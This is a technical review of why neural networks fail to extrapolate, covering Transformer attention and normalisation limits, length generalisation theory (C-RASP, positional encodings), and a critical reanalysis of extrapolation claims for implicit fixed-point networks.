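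Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small Transformers to decide whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The networks were also accurate on much longer sequences of such numbers. But when a sequence contained 70, attention put virtually all its weight on that number, and the network answered that all the numbers were positive. The network could still classify the numbers in such sequences correctly when tested on them one at a time, so it had the information needed to classify the whole sequence but did not use it.

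A large number could also worsen predictions for the ordinary numbers around it. The researchers gave another network examples of f(x) = x with the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. It predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65.

Naim, Bhar and colleagues identify softmax as a cause of these failures. They replaced its exponential function with a trainable one that grows more slowly for large positive scores, and report much better results on both tasks. However, higher temperatures, linear attention and several sparse alternatives to softmax brought no consistent improvement. If saturation were the only cause, higher temperatures would probably have helped.

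### Learning a straight line from examples in the prompt

In-context regression means predicting f(x) for a new input x from input-output pairs in the prompt, without changing the network's weights. A Transformer that does this well might have learned a general method for fitting functions, which would also work outside its training range.

An influential version of this idea comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If the keys and queries contain the inputs, and the values contain the outputs, the layer can compute

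(η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where N is the number of examples and η is a learning rate stored in the weights. This is what a linear model would predict for x after one step of gradient descent from zero. Single layers of linear attention that they trained on such tasks closely matched the construction.

Even this method extrapolates only in some respects. Doubling every yᵢ doubles the prediction, so the layer can handle lines steeper than any in training. But when the examples follow y = wx with a single input, the prediction is ηwx times the average of xᵢ². For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, that average is 1/3, so η = 3 gives the right answer. For inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, the average is 3, and the same η makes the prediction nine times too large. So a network can run a learning algorithm and still fail outside its training range if its weights fix the algorithm's settings,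 such as η.

Full Transformers failed even on lines steeper than those in training. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer Transformers on polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients but not of the inputs. The noiseless examples determined each polynomial exactly, so ordinary least squares made no error at any range. For straight lines, the Transformer's squared error, as a fraction of the average squared target, was 0.00002 in the training range, 0.15 at three times that range and 0.65 at ten times. Polynomials up to degree 6 gave similar results.

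In another test, they trained a Transformer on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. Accuracy fell sharply. Saturation caused by large numbers can't explain this, because the new inputs were no larger in magnitude than the old ones. ReLU networks trained only on positive inputs fail similarly because they learn little about the slope for negative inputs, but the experiment doesn't show that the Transformer failed for the same reason.

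Naim, Bolte and Asher computed 1/Σαₖ² from each head's attention weights αₖ to see whether attention became concentrated outside the training range. This value is n when n tokens share the weight equally and 1 when a single token has all of it. For new inputs up to nine times as large as in training, the value fell to an average of 1.8 in the first layer. They then flattened the attention by dividing the scores by a constant, both in networks that were already trained and in networks trained from scratch with the division in place.

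Flattening did not restore accuracy. The table shows the mean squared error on straight lines as the range of the slope and intercept widens. The last row is the calculated error from always predicting zero.

| Network | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Scores divided by 5 after training | 0.01 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 31.97 |
| Trained with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
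| Trained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| No attention or normalisation | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Naim, Bolte and Asher measured the concentration of attention with larger inputs, but they tested flatter attention only with larger coefficients. Flattening might still help with larger inputs.

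The network without attention gives better evidence about the failure on larger coefficients. It encodes each example with an MLP, averages the results and passes the average to another MLP. It learned in-context regression almost perfectly within the training range but failed even more badly than the Transformers outside it. So attention isn't necessary for this failure, although a two-layer network made only of attention layers also failed.

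The only network in the table that stayed accurate uses the Transformer just to compute features of the inputs. Ridge regression, a fixed formula, then fits those features to the outputs in the prompt, so multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies the prediction by ten, whatever the Transformer has learned. This works because the designers already knew which fitting method suited the task.

### Why normalisation before the output limits a prediction

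Many Transformers apply a final layer normalisation before computing the output. The following derivation shows that such a network cannot extrapolate even f(x) = x to arbitrarily large x.

Let z be the final list of d numbers, with mean μ and variance s². Layer normalisation first computes

z̃ = (z − μ) / √(s² + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. The squared deviations from the mean add up to ds², so the squared length of z̃ is ds²/(s² + ε), which is less than d. The length of z̃ is therefore less than √d, however large the numbers in z are.

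Layer normalisation then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned constant, and a linear readout turns the result into a prediction. Both steps are linear, so we can combine them:

f = u · z̃ + b,

where the vector u and the number b are fixed after training. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f − b| ≤ √d · ‖u‖.

For example, if d is 256, u has length 0.5 and b is 0, every prediction lies between −8 and 8. If the target is f(x) = x and the input is 100, the error is at least 92. Training can widen this range by making u longer, but the range is fixed once training ends.

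Naim, Bolte and Asher prove a more general version, with any continuous function in place of the linear readout, so no such Transformer can match a non-constant polynomial over an unbounded domain. The bound derived here holds for any finite network with any weights, as long as normalisation comes last, whereas the result of Ziomek and colleagues concerns infinitely wide networks.

RMSNorm skips subtracting the mean but still keeps the normalised vector's length below √d, so replacing layer normalisation with it does not avoid the bound. Moving normalisation inside the network can. In a pre-norm Transformer, each block normalises a copy of its input and adds its output to the original input. Large numbers can then pass through the additions unchanged, and without a final normalisation the prediction has no fixed limit. The linear attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues has no normalisation,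 and its prediction is linear in the new input.

A network with final normalisation can also produce predictions beyond the limit if something outside the network restores the scale. One way is to divide the outputs in the prompt by their typical size and multiply the prediction by the same number. When Naim, Bolte and Asher tried this, the error fell for coefficients far outside the training range but rose from 0.000009 to 0.10 within it. In a language model that writes numbers as digits, the limit applies to the score of each possible token, not to the number the digits spell out.

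Removing the bound does not by itself make a network extrapolate. The Transformer trained without final normalisation could make large predictions, but its error at ten times the coefficient range was higher than that of the standard Transformer. The bound also doesn't determine where predictions level off. In one network trained on straight lines, predictions settled near −0.39 for very large positive inputs and near 0.15 for very large negative ones, well inside the range of outputs the network had produced in training.

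Naim, Bolte and Asher partially explain this levelling off by analysing a single attention layer without normalisation or positional encodings. As the new input x grows, some heads attend almost entirely to x, and others to the largest or smallest number in the prompt. The layer's output approaches x·a + c, where the vector a depends on the weights and the number of examples. The examples' values affect only c, which becomes negligible beside x·a. If normalisation follows, it removes the size of x and leaves little more than the direction of a and the sign of x. The prediction then approaches one constant for large positive inputs and another for large negative ones, whatever function the examples came from.

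## Why Transformers fail on longer sequences

A sequence longer than those in the training data contains new positions as well as more items. A Transformer learns to use the positions that occur in training, and a rule that works at all of them may not work at later ones.

### Copying by position

Suppose a Transformer has to copy a string of letters. The input is n letters followed by a colon, and the network then writes the letters again, one at a time. The letters occupy positions 1 to n and the colon is at position n + 1. When the latest token is at position p, the next letter to write is the one at position

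p − n.

At the colon, for example, p is n + 1, so the network should write the first letter.

Training on strings of 1 to 20 letters covers only 210 combinations of n and p. A network could store these in a table, with entries such as "if the colon is at position 6 and the latest token is at position 8, copy the letter at position 3." The table would also work on new strings of those lengths, because the letters don't affect which position to copy. Testing on held-out strings of the same lengths therefore can't distinguish a network that stores the table from one that subtracts n from p.

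The table fails on a string of 25 letters. The colon is at position 26, which has no entry in the table. Positions 21 to 25 hold letters to be copied, but in training they held only the colon or part of the copy. The network must write the last ten letters from positions 41 to 50, but in training it never wrote a letter from a position beyond 40.

Another rule ignores position numbers. After writing the first letter, the network finds that letter in the original string and writes the one that follows it, then repeats this with each letter it writes. This works at any length if no letter occurs twice. But in "babc", both a and c follow b, so the network would need more context to choose between them. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, including how it encodes position.

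### Ways of encoding position

Absolute encodings add to each token a vector that depends on its position. If the network learns these vectors, those for positions beyond the longest training sequence keep their random starting values. Sinusoidal encodings compute the vectors from sines and cosines, so they are defined at every position, but the layers that use them have not been trained on positions beyond that length.

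With relative encodings, the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions, so their inner product depends on position only through the distance. Relative encodings alone don't solve the copying problem, because the letter to copy is always n positions before the latest token, and longer strings still require distances that didn't occur in training.

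Randomised encodings give training tokens position numbers from a much wider range than the training sequences need. For example, a sequence of 41 tokens could use 41 different numbers drawn between 1 and 1,000 and sorted. Training then includes large position numbers, so longer test sequences need no new ones. But the gaps between neighbouring tokens' position numbers vary, so the network can't reliably find a letter by subtracting a fixed number.

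A Transformer can also work without any positional encoding (NoPE). Language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this conveys some information about order. If the sequence begins with a special start token, a head that attends equally to all available tokens gives the start token a weight of 1/i at position i. Later layers can use this weight to work out i.

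A single attention layer can't count without a start token or positional encoding. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attention computes averages. Writing a sequence twice doubles every count but leaves the averages unchanged.

### What comparisons of encodings found

Even large models failed to generalise to longer sequences in early experiments. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues found that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, although training on 30 digits did allow generalisation to 60. ALiBi, introduced in 2022, was a method for training on short sequences and testing on long ones. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues showed that the choice of positional encoding strongly affected length generalisation on reasoning and mathematical tasks.

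A recent comparison suggests that no encoding is best for every task. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small Transformers from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They trained each of the 27 combinations of nine encodings and three model sizes with five random seeds. A task counted as solved if a single network scored at least 90 per cent at every test size. For tasks with a single answer, they rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scored zero.

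Sinusoidal encodings worked for looking up the symbol at a given position if the position was always among the first 20. Relative encodings worked for finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it. Only NoPE with a start token worked for brackets of one type with unlimited nesting. The comparison did not include randomised encodings.

The second of these tasks, 1-hop induction, resembles the copying rule that ignores position numbers. Five of the 27 configurations solved it up to size 256. But the sequences used only four symbols, so the previous occurrence of a symbol was about four tokens back on average, however long the sequence. Copying a long string requires the network to attend to tokens much further back.

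### Counting past the training length

Yehudai and colleagues trained small Transformers to count how often tokens occurred in a sequence. They used about 1.5 million training sequences of 50 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32, and test sequences of up to 400 tokens. In their words, the error "explodes" once test sequences are longer than the training sequences. They divided the error by the expected count, so larger counts alone don't explain the increase.

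The networks used learned absolute position vectors, so the vectors for positions 51 to 400 were never trained. This could have caused the failure even if the networks had learned a sound way of counting. Some of the small Transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues could decide whether at least half the bits in a sequence were 1s, at sizes up to 256. That task requires comparing counts but not reporting them as numbers.

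One way for a Transformer to count how often a token appears is to make that token attend only to tokens identical to itself. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, and an MLP has to turn 1/c back into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer needs a number of units proportional to the sequence length to do this accurately.

Suppose such an MLP inside a Transformer has learned the function 1/x from counts up to 10, so the smallest training value of x is 0.1. If, like the ReLU networks discussed earlier, it continues in a straight line below 0.1, with the slope of 1/x at that point, it returns 15 for a count of 20 and 17.5 for a count of 40. Its answer never exceeds 20, however large the count.

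### Programs that work at every length

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which tasks allow length generalisation. They used RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a Transformer. Some operations compute a value separately at each position, as the MLPs do, while others select positions and combine their values, as attention does. RASP-L is a version of RASP that forbids most arithmetic with position numbers. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but can't compute p − n.

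According to the RASP-L conjecture, a Transformer generalises to longer sequences on a task if and only if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Zhou and colleagues supported this with experiments but did not prove it.

C-RASP is a more precise successor. Its programs compute true-or-false values and whole numbers at each position, using four kinds of instruction:

- test whether the current token is a particular symbol
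- combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not"
- count the positions so far at which a value is true
- add or subtract fixed multiples of counts, and compare the result with a fixed number.

The same program has to work for inputs of every length. Counting is the only way to move information between positions, and an attention head can count by attending equally to all earlier tokens.

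Checking whether brackets of one type are balanced is possible in C-RASP:

1. At each position, test whether the number of opening brackets so far is at least the number of closing ones.
2. Count the positions at which this test fails.
3. Accept the string if that count is zero and the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

For "())(", the totals are equal, but the test fails at the third bracket, so the program rejects the string.

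Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is outside C-RASP. A program can count the 1s, but no instruction tests whether a count is odd. The program could compare the count with 1, 3, 5 and so on, but longer strings would require a longer program.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner generalises to all lengths on tasks expressible in C-RASP. The learner takes every input up to some length and returns the simplest Transformer that fits them all. The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough, but doesn't give that length. It also doesn't show that gradient descent behaves like this learner.

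### How well C-RASP predicts trained networks

The table compares C-RASP with some of Altabaa and colleagues' results. The middle column shows results for networks with RoPE, which they trained and tested on inputs of the same size. The last column shows their length generalisation results with all nine encodings.

| Task | In C-RASP? | Learned at size 256? | Trained to 32, solved to 256? |
|---|---|---|---|
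| Majority of bits | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no |
| Binary addition | no | no | no |
| One bracket type, depth up to 4 | yes | yes | no |
| One bracket type, any depth | yes | no | yes |
| Two bracket types, any depth | no | no | no |
| 1-hop induction | no | yes | yes |
| 2-hop induction | no | no | no |

C-RASP correctly predicted whether networks would generalise to longer sequences on 13 of the 16 tasks in the full comparison, more than any of the other six theories. But the networks failed on ten of the tasks, so always predicting failure would have been correct for 10 of the 16.

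Some successes were also rare. For brackets of one type with unlimited depth, only one of the 135 trained networks was accurate up to size 256. C-RASP shows that a suitable Transformer exists, but training seldom produced it. C-RASP also excludes 1-hop induction because its programs can't attend to positions according to their content, although real attention can.

A prediction that a network will fail can be correct without identifying the cause. On parity, the networks trained on the most data classified only 50 to 59 per cent of their own training examples correctly, even with eight-bit inputs, so gradient descent had failed before length generalisation became an issue. Networks also failed at binary addition on inputs of the same size as in training, but their accuracy rose with more data and varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this failure to difficulty in learning,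 and note that other researchers have succeeded by changing how the network encodes digit positions.

### A disagreement over regular languages

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Researchers disagree about which of these languages a Transformer trained on short strings can also recognise at longer lengths.

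Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, studied Transformers with a causal mask, no positional encoding, and a fixed number of bits in every calculation. They proved that these networks recognise only languages that a finite automaton can recognise without returning to a state it has left. One such language is the set of strings that contain an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The set of strings that repeat "ab" any number of times is outside this class, because its automaton has to alternate between two states. Li and Cotterell reported that trained Transformers generalised to longer strings on languages inside the class and failed on languages outside it.

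In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) argue that the right class is larger. They give a procedure for deciding whether a regular language is in C-RASP, and show that all regular languages in C-RASP can be built from bracket languages of limited depth. The class includes repetitions of "ab", which a program can recognise by comparing the counts of a's and b's.

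In one experiment, Transformers without positional encoding were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols from 125 regular languages, then tested on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths. On the others, it usually collapsed soon after length 50.

Two languages with very similar descriptions illustrate the distinction. Strings in the first are made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and strings in the second are made of "ab" and "aabb". In both languages, the number of a's minus the number of b's doesn't determine the machine's state. In the "bbaa" language, this difference is −1 after both "b" and "bba", but the next symbol must be b after "b" and a after "bba". A C-RASP program can tell these cases apart by counting the earlier positions at which the difference was −1 or −2. No C-RASP program can do the same for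 the "aabb" language. Yang, Veseli and colleagues found that length generalisation differed between the two languages.

Test length may explain part of the disagreement. When an attention head counts by averaging over n tokens, changing the count by one changes its output by 1/n. At fixed precision, that change rounds to zero once n is large enough, much as softmax dispersion eventually hides a single item. Strings of length 500 may be too short for this to happen. A network could therefore generalise to ten times its training length without contradicting a theorem about strings of every length.

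The tasks also differ. Li and Cotterell's theorem concerns a single decision to accept or reject a string. Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained their networks to predict the machine's state after every symbol, which gives much more information about the rule than one answer per string.

For each language, they also chose the settings that did best on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 seeds until five reached perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The main results show the best of the five. Networks still failed on languages outside C-RASP under the same selection, so selection doesn't explain why they did better on languages inside it. But the successes show what a network can learn under favourable conditions, which may differ from what one ordinary training run produces. Altabaa and colleagues used only five seeds per configuration and found no length generalisation for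 brackets nested up to four deep, even though that language is in C-RASP.

### What a guarantee would require

Suppose we know that some C-RASP program of at most a certain size solves a task. There are finitely many programs within that limit, and any two that behave differently disagree on some string. So for every size limit, training strings up to some finite length are enough to identify the program's behaviour at every length.

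*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute such a length from the program size, even for programs with only two layers of counting. The proof shows that C-RASP programs can encode equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. An algorithm that computed the length could therefore decide whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, which is known to be impossible. The result extends to Transformers with two or more layers if the precision inside attention can grow with the input length.

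The theorem assumes the learner has every string up to the chosen length, correctly labelled, so the difficulty doesn't come from limited data or imperfect training. It rules out a general formula for how long the training strings must be, but it doesn't imply that Transformers fail on any particular task.

A formula exists in simpler cases. For programs with one layer of counting, earlier work found a bound that grows polynomially with the largest constant in the program. For Transformers with fixed precision throughout, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that a length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and that some tasks require exponential length.

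An example shows why the length can be exponential. Suppose one program accepts strings with at least 1,000 a's, and another accepts those with at least 1,001. They agree on every string shorter than 1,000 symbols. Writing 1,000 takes about ten binary digits, and each further digit roughly doubles the length needed to tell two such programs apart.

### A few long strings or many short ones

Real training uses a limited sample of strings, so the number of strings matters as well as their length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies both for Transformers with fixed precision, a causal mask, and no positional encoding or layer normalisation. It assumes that a Transformer no larger than the one being trained can compute the target exactly. Its main result replaces gradient descent with a learner that draws weights at random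 until the network fits every training example.

They compare the trained network with the target by running both on the same string. A machine that tracks whether the two have disagreed can move through at most C stages and never goes back. So if the networks agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

With random strings, each new symbol moves the machine to its next stage with a probability of at least 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols, until it reaches a stage it can't leave. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. If the learner fits N random strings of length up to K, then with high probability its error rate on strings of any greater maximum length is at most

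constant / (N · a(K)),

where the constant depends on the sizes of the networks, the numerical precision and the required level of confidence.

Suppose there are two symbols and C is 10. The table shows how many training strings the bound requires for the same error rate, relative to K = 40. The last column multiplies the number of strings by K to compare total training data.

| K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols |
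|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, because very few strings of length 10 reach the target's last stage and show how it behaves there, while most strings of length 20 do. Doubling the length again reduces the number needed only slightly, so the total amount of data increases. The theorem gives no guarantee for strings shorter than length 10, however many there are.

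Henry and colleagues also construct cases in which the error does depend on N and a(K) in this way, so the trade-off is not just a weakness of the upper bound. They report that experiments, including tests on strings five times as long as those in training, supported the prediction.

The bound is much less useful for choosing the training length of a large language model. One of the two formulas for C grows exponentially with attention head size. The other grows so quickly with the number of layers and vocabulary size that it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ for a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even if the formula's unspecified constant is only 1. The theorem also relies on random strings, which are very unlike text. In ordinary text, the examples that distinguish a general rule from a shortcut may be rare at every length, so longer documents would help only if they contained more of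 these examples.

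## Implicit networks and what their extrapolation results show

Decugis and colleagues report that implicit networks, which repeat one step until their hidden state stops changing, extrapolate far better than MLPs, Transformers and other baselines. They attribute this to the networks' flexible depth. But all their mathematical tasks have a linear solution, and their implicit network contains a direct linear path from input to output.

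### The fixed-point equation

The model comes from El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*. For an input vector u, the prediction is

ŷ = Cx + Du, where x = φ(Ax + Bu).

A, B, C and D are matrices of learned weights, and φ is the ReLU in the networks of Decugis and colleagues. To find the hidden state x, the computer starts from x = 0 and keeps replacing x with φ(Ax + Bu). It stops when every entry changes by less than 3 × 10⁻⁶, or after a set number of iterations. With one input and one hidden unit, for example, A = 0.5, B = 1 and u = 1 give the states 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach the solution x = 2.

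Not every A gives exactly one solution. The equation x = max(0, 2x + 1) has none, and x = max(0, 2x − 1) has two, 0 and 1. Decugis and colleagues prevent both cases by limiting ‖A‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. El Ghaoui and colleagues show that a value below 1 guarantees exactly one solution.

If the entries of two states differ by at most δ, then after multiplication by A they differ by at most ‖A‖∞ · δ. Adding the same Bu to both leaves the difference unchanged, and the ReLU never increases it. When ‖A‖∞ < 1, each step therefore brings any two different states closer together. A step leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions could not move closer together. There can therefore be only one solution, and the iteration approaches it from any starting point.

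A feedforward network is a special case in which A has nonzero entries only above its diagonal. Each hidden unit then depends only on units later in the list, so the computer can calculate them one by one, starting from the last. Nonzero entries on or below the diagonal allow a unit to influence itself, directly or through other units. Decugis and colleagues call this closed-loop feedback.

### Results on mathematical tasks

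Decugis and colleagues trained the networks on 10,000 examples of each task and then tested them on inputs further and further from the training range.

| Task | Training inputs | Furthest test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Return ten numbers unchanged | −5 to 5 | −205 to 205 |
| Add or subtract two partial sums of 50 numbers | −1 to 1 | −50,000 to 50,000 |
| Running average of ten numbers | normal, mean 3 | normal, mean 103 |
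| Position of the largest of ten numbers | 0 to 1 | 0 to 100,000 |

In the second task, each partial sum covers a range of positions, such as the 3rd to the 10th number. The network doesn't receive these positions as input, so they have to be the same for every example.

On the first task, the implicit network's mean squared error stayed below 5 for inputs up to ±30. At ±205, it was about a thousandth of the MLP's error and a hundred-thousandth of the Transformer's. On addition and subtraction, the implicit network's error stayed below 1 for inputs up to about ±50. The error of NALU, a network designed for arithmetic, already exceeded 10¹⁰ at ±5.

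The implicit network's error on the running average hardly changed as the mean rose. Its accuracy at finding the largest number was also nearly constant, at 93.7 per cent for inputs up to 100. It was more accurate on this task than the LSTM (a recurrent network that reads one number at a time) and the Transformers. One Transformer stayed near 90 per cent, but it received the previous answer as part of its input and could reach that accuracy by repeating it.

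Decugis and colleagues attribute the results to the other networks overfitting and learning spurious features. They argue that implicit networks grow deeper when an input is unfamiliar and use feedback to correct errors. They also suggest that, during training, faster convergence limits overfitting. They do not report how much the results varied between random seeds.

### The linear path

The term Du offers a simpler explanation, which Decugis and colleagues do not consider. If C is zero, the hidden state has no effect and the network computes only ŷ = Du. This is enough for every task in the table:

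- For returning the input, D is the identity matrix.
- For addition, each entry of D is the number of partial sums that include that input. For subtraction, it is 1, −1 or 0.
- For the running average, row j of D has 1/j in its first j places and zeros elsewhere.
- For finding the largest number, D is again the identity matrix. The ten scores then equal the ten inputs, so the highest score is in the right position.

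These solutions are exact for inputs of any size. Training evidently did not produce them exactly, since the last one would be right every time and the trained network was right 93.7 per cent of the time. But a small error in D is enough to explain the addition results. For inputs between −50 and 50, the implicit network's squared error was 3.06, the same as that of a linear model whose 50 weights were each off by about 0.0086.

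The MLPs had no such path. In the first task, the MLP had to pass ten numbers through layers of only nine units, so the input can always change in some direction without changing the first layer's values, and therefore without changing the output. Such a network can't return its input exactly, even within the training range. If it lost one of the ten numbers and returned the others perfectly, its mean squared error would be 0.83 on the training range and 1,400 at ±205.

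The other baselines had different obstacles. An LSTM passes its memory through tanh before the output, so a final linear layer can produce only a limited range of values, but the correct running average rose to about 103. Transformers use layer normalisation, which also limits the prediction if the normalisation comes last. NALU has an additive path, but an input-dependent gate mixes it with a multiplicative one, and earlier work found the network very unstable to train.

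Decugis and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by training a version of the implicit network in which A had to stay upper-triangular. This constraint makes the network feedforward but keeps the linear path. The table gives the results at a shift of 100, which for addition and subtraction means inputs between −50 and 50.

| Task | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, squared error | 3.06 | 4.07 |
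| Subtraction, squared error | 0.953 | 1.80 |
| Running average, squared error | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Largest number, accuracy | 93.7% | 91.8% |

Feedback helped on all four tasks, although according to the paper's text, removing it did not harm addition. The differences are small compared with the failures the experiments were meant to explain. On addition, the error was 3.06 with feedback and 4.07 without it, while always predicting zero would give an error of at least 3,300. A feedforward network with a linear path therefore extrapolated almost as well as the full model. The two errors correspond to average errors of 0.0086 and 0.0099 in the 50 weights, a difference that a change of seed might produce. Removing feedback also removed about half the weights in A.

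A direct test would remove Du from the implicit network or add the same term to the MLP. Decugis and colleagues report neither.

### Larger inputs give proportionally larger outputs

The equation has another consequence that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose x is the hidden state for the input u, and multiply the input by a positive number t. Since the ReLU satisfies φ(tz) = tφ(z),

φ(A(tx) + B(tu)) = tφ(Ax + Bu) = tx.

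So multiplying the input u by a positive number t also multiplies the hidden state x and the prediction by t. This makes the network exactly linear along the entire length of every ray from the origin. An ordinary ReLU network with biases (constants added in each layer) becomes linear along a ray only after the last point where its slope changes.

The derivation requires a network without biases. The equation has none, though El Ghaoui and colleagues note that appending a 1 to the input can add them. Decugis and colleagues report 42,680 parameters for their earthquake network, exactly the number of entries in the four matrices for 30 inputs, 190 hidden units and four outputs. Biases would add another 194.

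In three of the four tasks in the table, the test inputs are scaled-up versions of the training inputs. For a network of this form, those tests provide almost no new information. Inputs of ±205 are 41 times as large as those in training, so the error is 41 times as large and the squared error 1,681 times as large, however well the network learned the task. When the task is to find the largest number, scaling the input multiplies all ten scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so accuracy would stay the same even with random weights.

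The running average differs in that its test inputs have a higher mean than the training inputs but the same spread, so the linear path can explain its result but scaling does not.

This property helps when the target scales in the same way and hurts otherwise. With a single input, the network's graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so it can't fit x² even on the training range. Adding biases would allow a good fit there, but the network would still extrapolate poorly. Each combination of active and inactive units holds on a convex region of inputs, where the fixed-point equation is linear. The network therefore eventually becomes linear along any ray, as other ReLU networks do.

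Other activation functions do not remove the limit. El Ghaoui and colleagues prove that if φ never increases differences and ‖A‖∞ is below 1, the prediction can't change faster than

‖B‖∞‖C‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞) + ‖D‖∞

times the change in the input. The slope of x² eventually exceeds any such number.

Implicit models with a different step can represent curved functions. For example, the equation y = (y + u/y)/2 has the positive solution √u for every positive u, and repeated steps converge to it. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) shows that a simple step can represent increasingly complex functions as the number of iterations grows. A network could extrapolate the square root correctly this way, but it would have to learn the right step from limited data.

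### Why larger inputs take more iterations

Decugis and colleagues support their claim about depth with iteration counts. The networks needed about 15 iterations for addition, 30 for subtraction and 175 for finding the largest number, and the counts rose as test inputs moved away from the training range. They interpret the count as a sign of how difficult the task is for the network.

But the stopping rule alone would make the counts rise. Starting from zero, every state in the sequence for tu is t times the corresponding state for u. The change at each iteration is therefore also t times as large, and it takes longer to fall below the fixed threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁶. If each change is r times the one before, making the input ten times larger adds

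ln 10 / ln(1/r)

iterations. That is 3.3 extra iterations for r = 0.5 and 22 for r = 0.9. The larger input is no harder, because stopping after the original number of iterations would give exactly t times the original prediction. With a threshold relative to the size of the state, the count would not rise at all. The increases that Decugis and colleagues plot are for arithmetic and for finding the largest number, where the test inputs are stretched in exactly this way.

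Iteration counts for different tasks are also hard to compare because r depends on the learned matrix A. *Gradient Descent Optimizes Infinite-Depth ReLU Implicit Networks with Linear Widths* (2022) notes that the norm of A changes during training, and uses this to explain why several earlier studies saw the number of iterations grow. The count also depends on the model's design. In *Solve the Loop* (2026), a standard equilibrium model needed more iterations as training went on, while a different design soon needed only the minimum number because it learned to start close to the fixed point.

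### Share prices and earthquakes

A linear path is less likely to be the whole explanation on real data. Decugis and colleagues trained networks to predict the volatility of shares in AMC, a cinema chain, from the previous hour's prices. The training data ended in 2020, and the test year was 2021, when volatility rose sharply. The table gives the paper's mean absolute percentage errors.

| Model | Training | 2021 |
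|---|---|---|
| Implicit recurrent network | 2.61 | 1.71 |
| MLP | 5.51 | 2.87 |
| Linear regression | 7.19 | 3.94 |
| LSTM | 10.5 | 5.46 |
| Transformer | 12.2 | 6.51 |

Linear regression did much worse than the implicit network, so the hidden state contributed. However, the implicit network's lead over the MLP did not grow with the shift. The MLP's error was 2.1 times the implicit network's in training and 1.7 times in 2021. Percentage errors fell in 2021 partly because volatility was so much higher. The implicit network's typical absolute error that year was about 150 times its training value.

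In another test on an artificial series with sudden spikes, the implicit network's squared error was about a third of the LSTM's and the Transformer's. The same formula generated the spikes in the training and test data, so the test mainly measures in-distribution accuracy.

For earthquakes, the networks had to predict the location, depth and travel time from simulated recordings at five stations. The training earthquakes lay roughly around the Pacific, and the test regions were up to 90 degrees of longitude further away. The baseline was EikoNet, a network designed for seismic data. At 90 degrees, the implicit network was more accurate than EikoNet by an average of 11 degrees in longitude and 2 degrees in latitude.

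The implicit network did worse than EikoNet on depth and time, especially at larger shifts. At the largest shift for which Decugis and colleagues give figures, its error had grown by 409 km in depth and 9.2 seconds in time. The linear path might explain why these outputs differ from longitude and latitude. The inputs include the stations' coordinates, so a network can estimate the earthquake's longitude and latitude by adding an offset to them, and that rule still works in new regions. Depth and travel time aren't related to the stations' coordinates so simply. Testing this explanation would again require a network without Du.

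### Harder problems that need more steps

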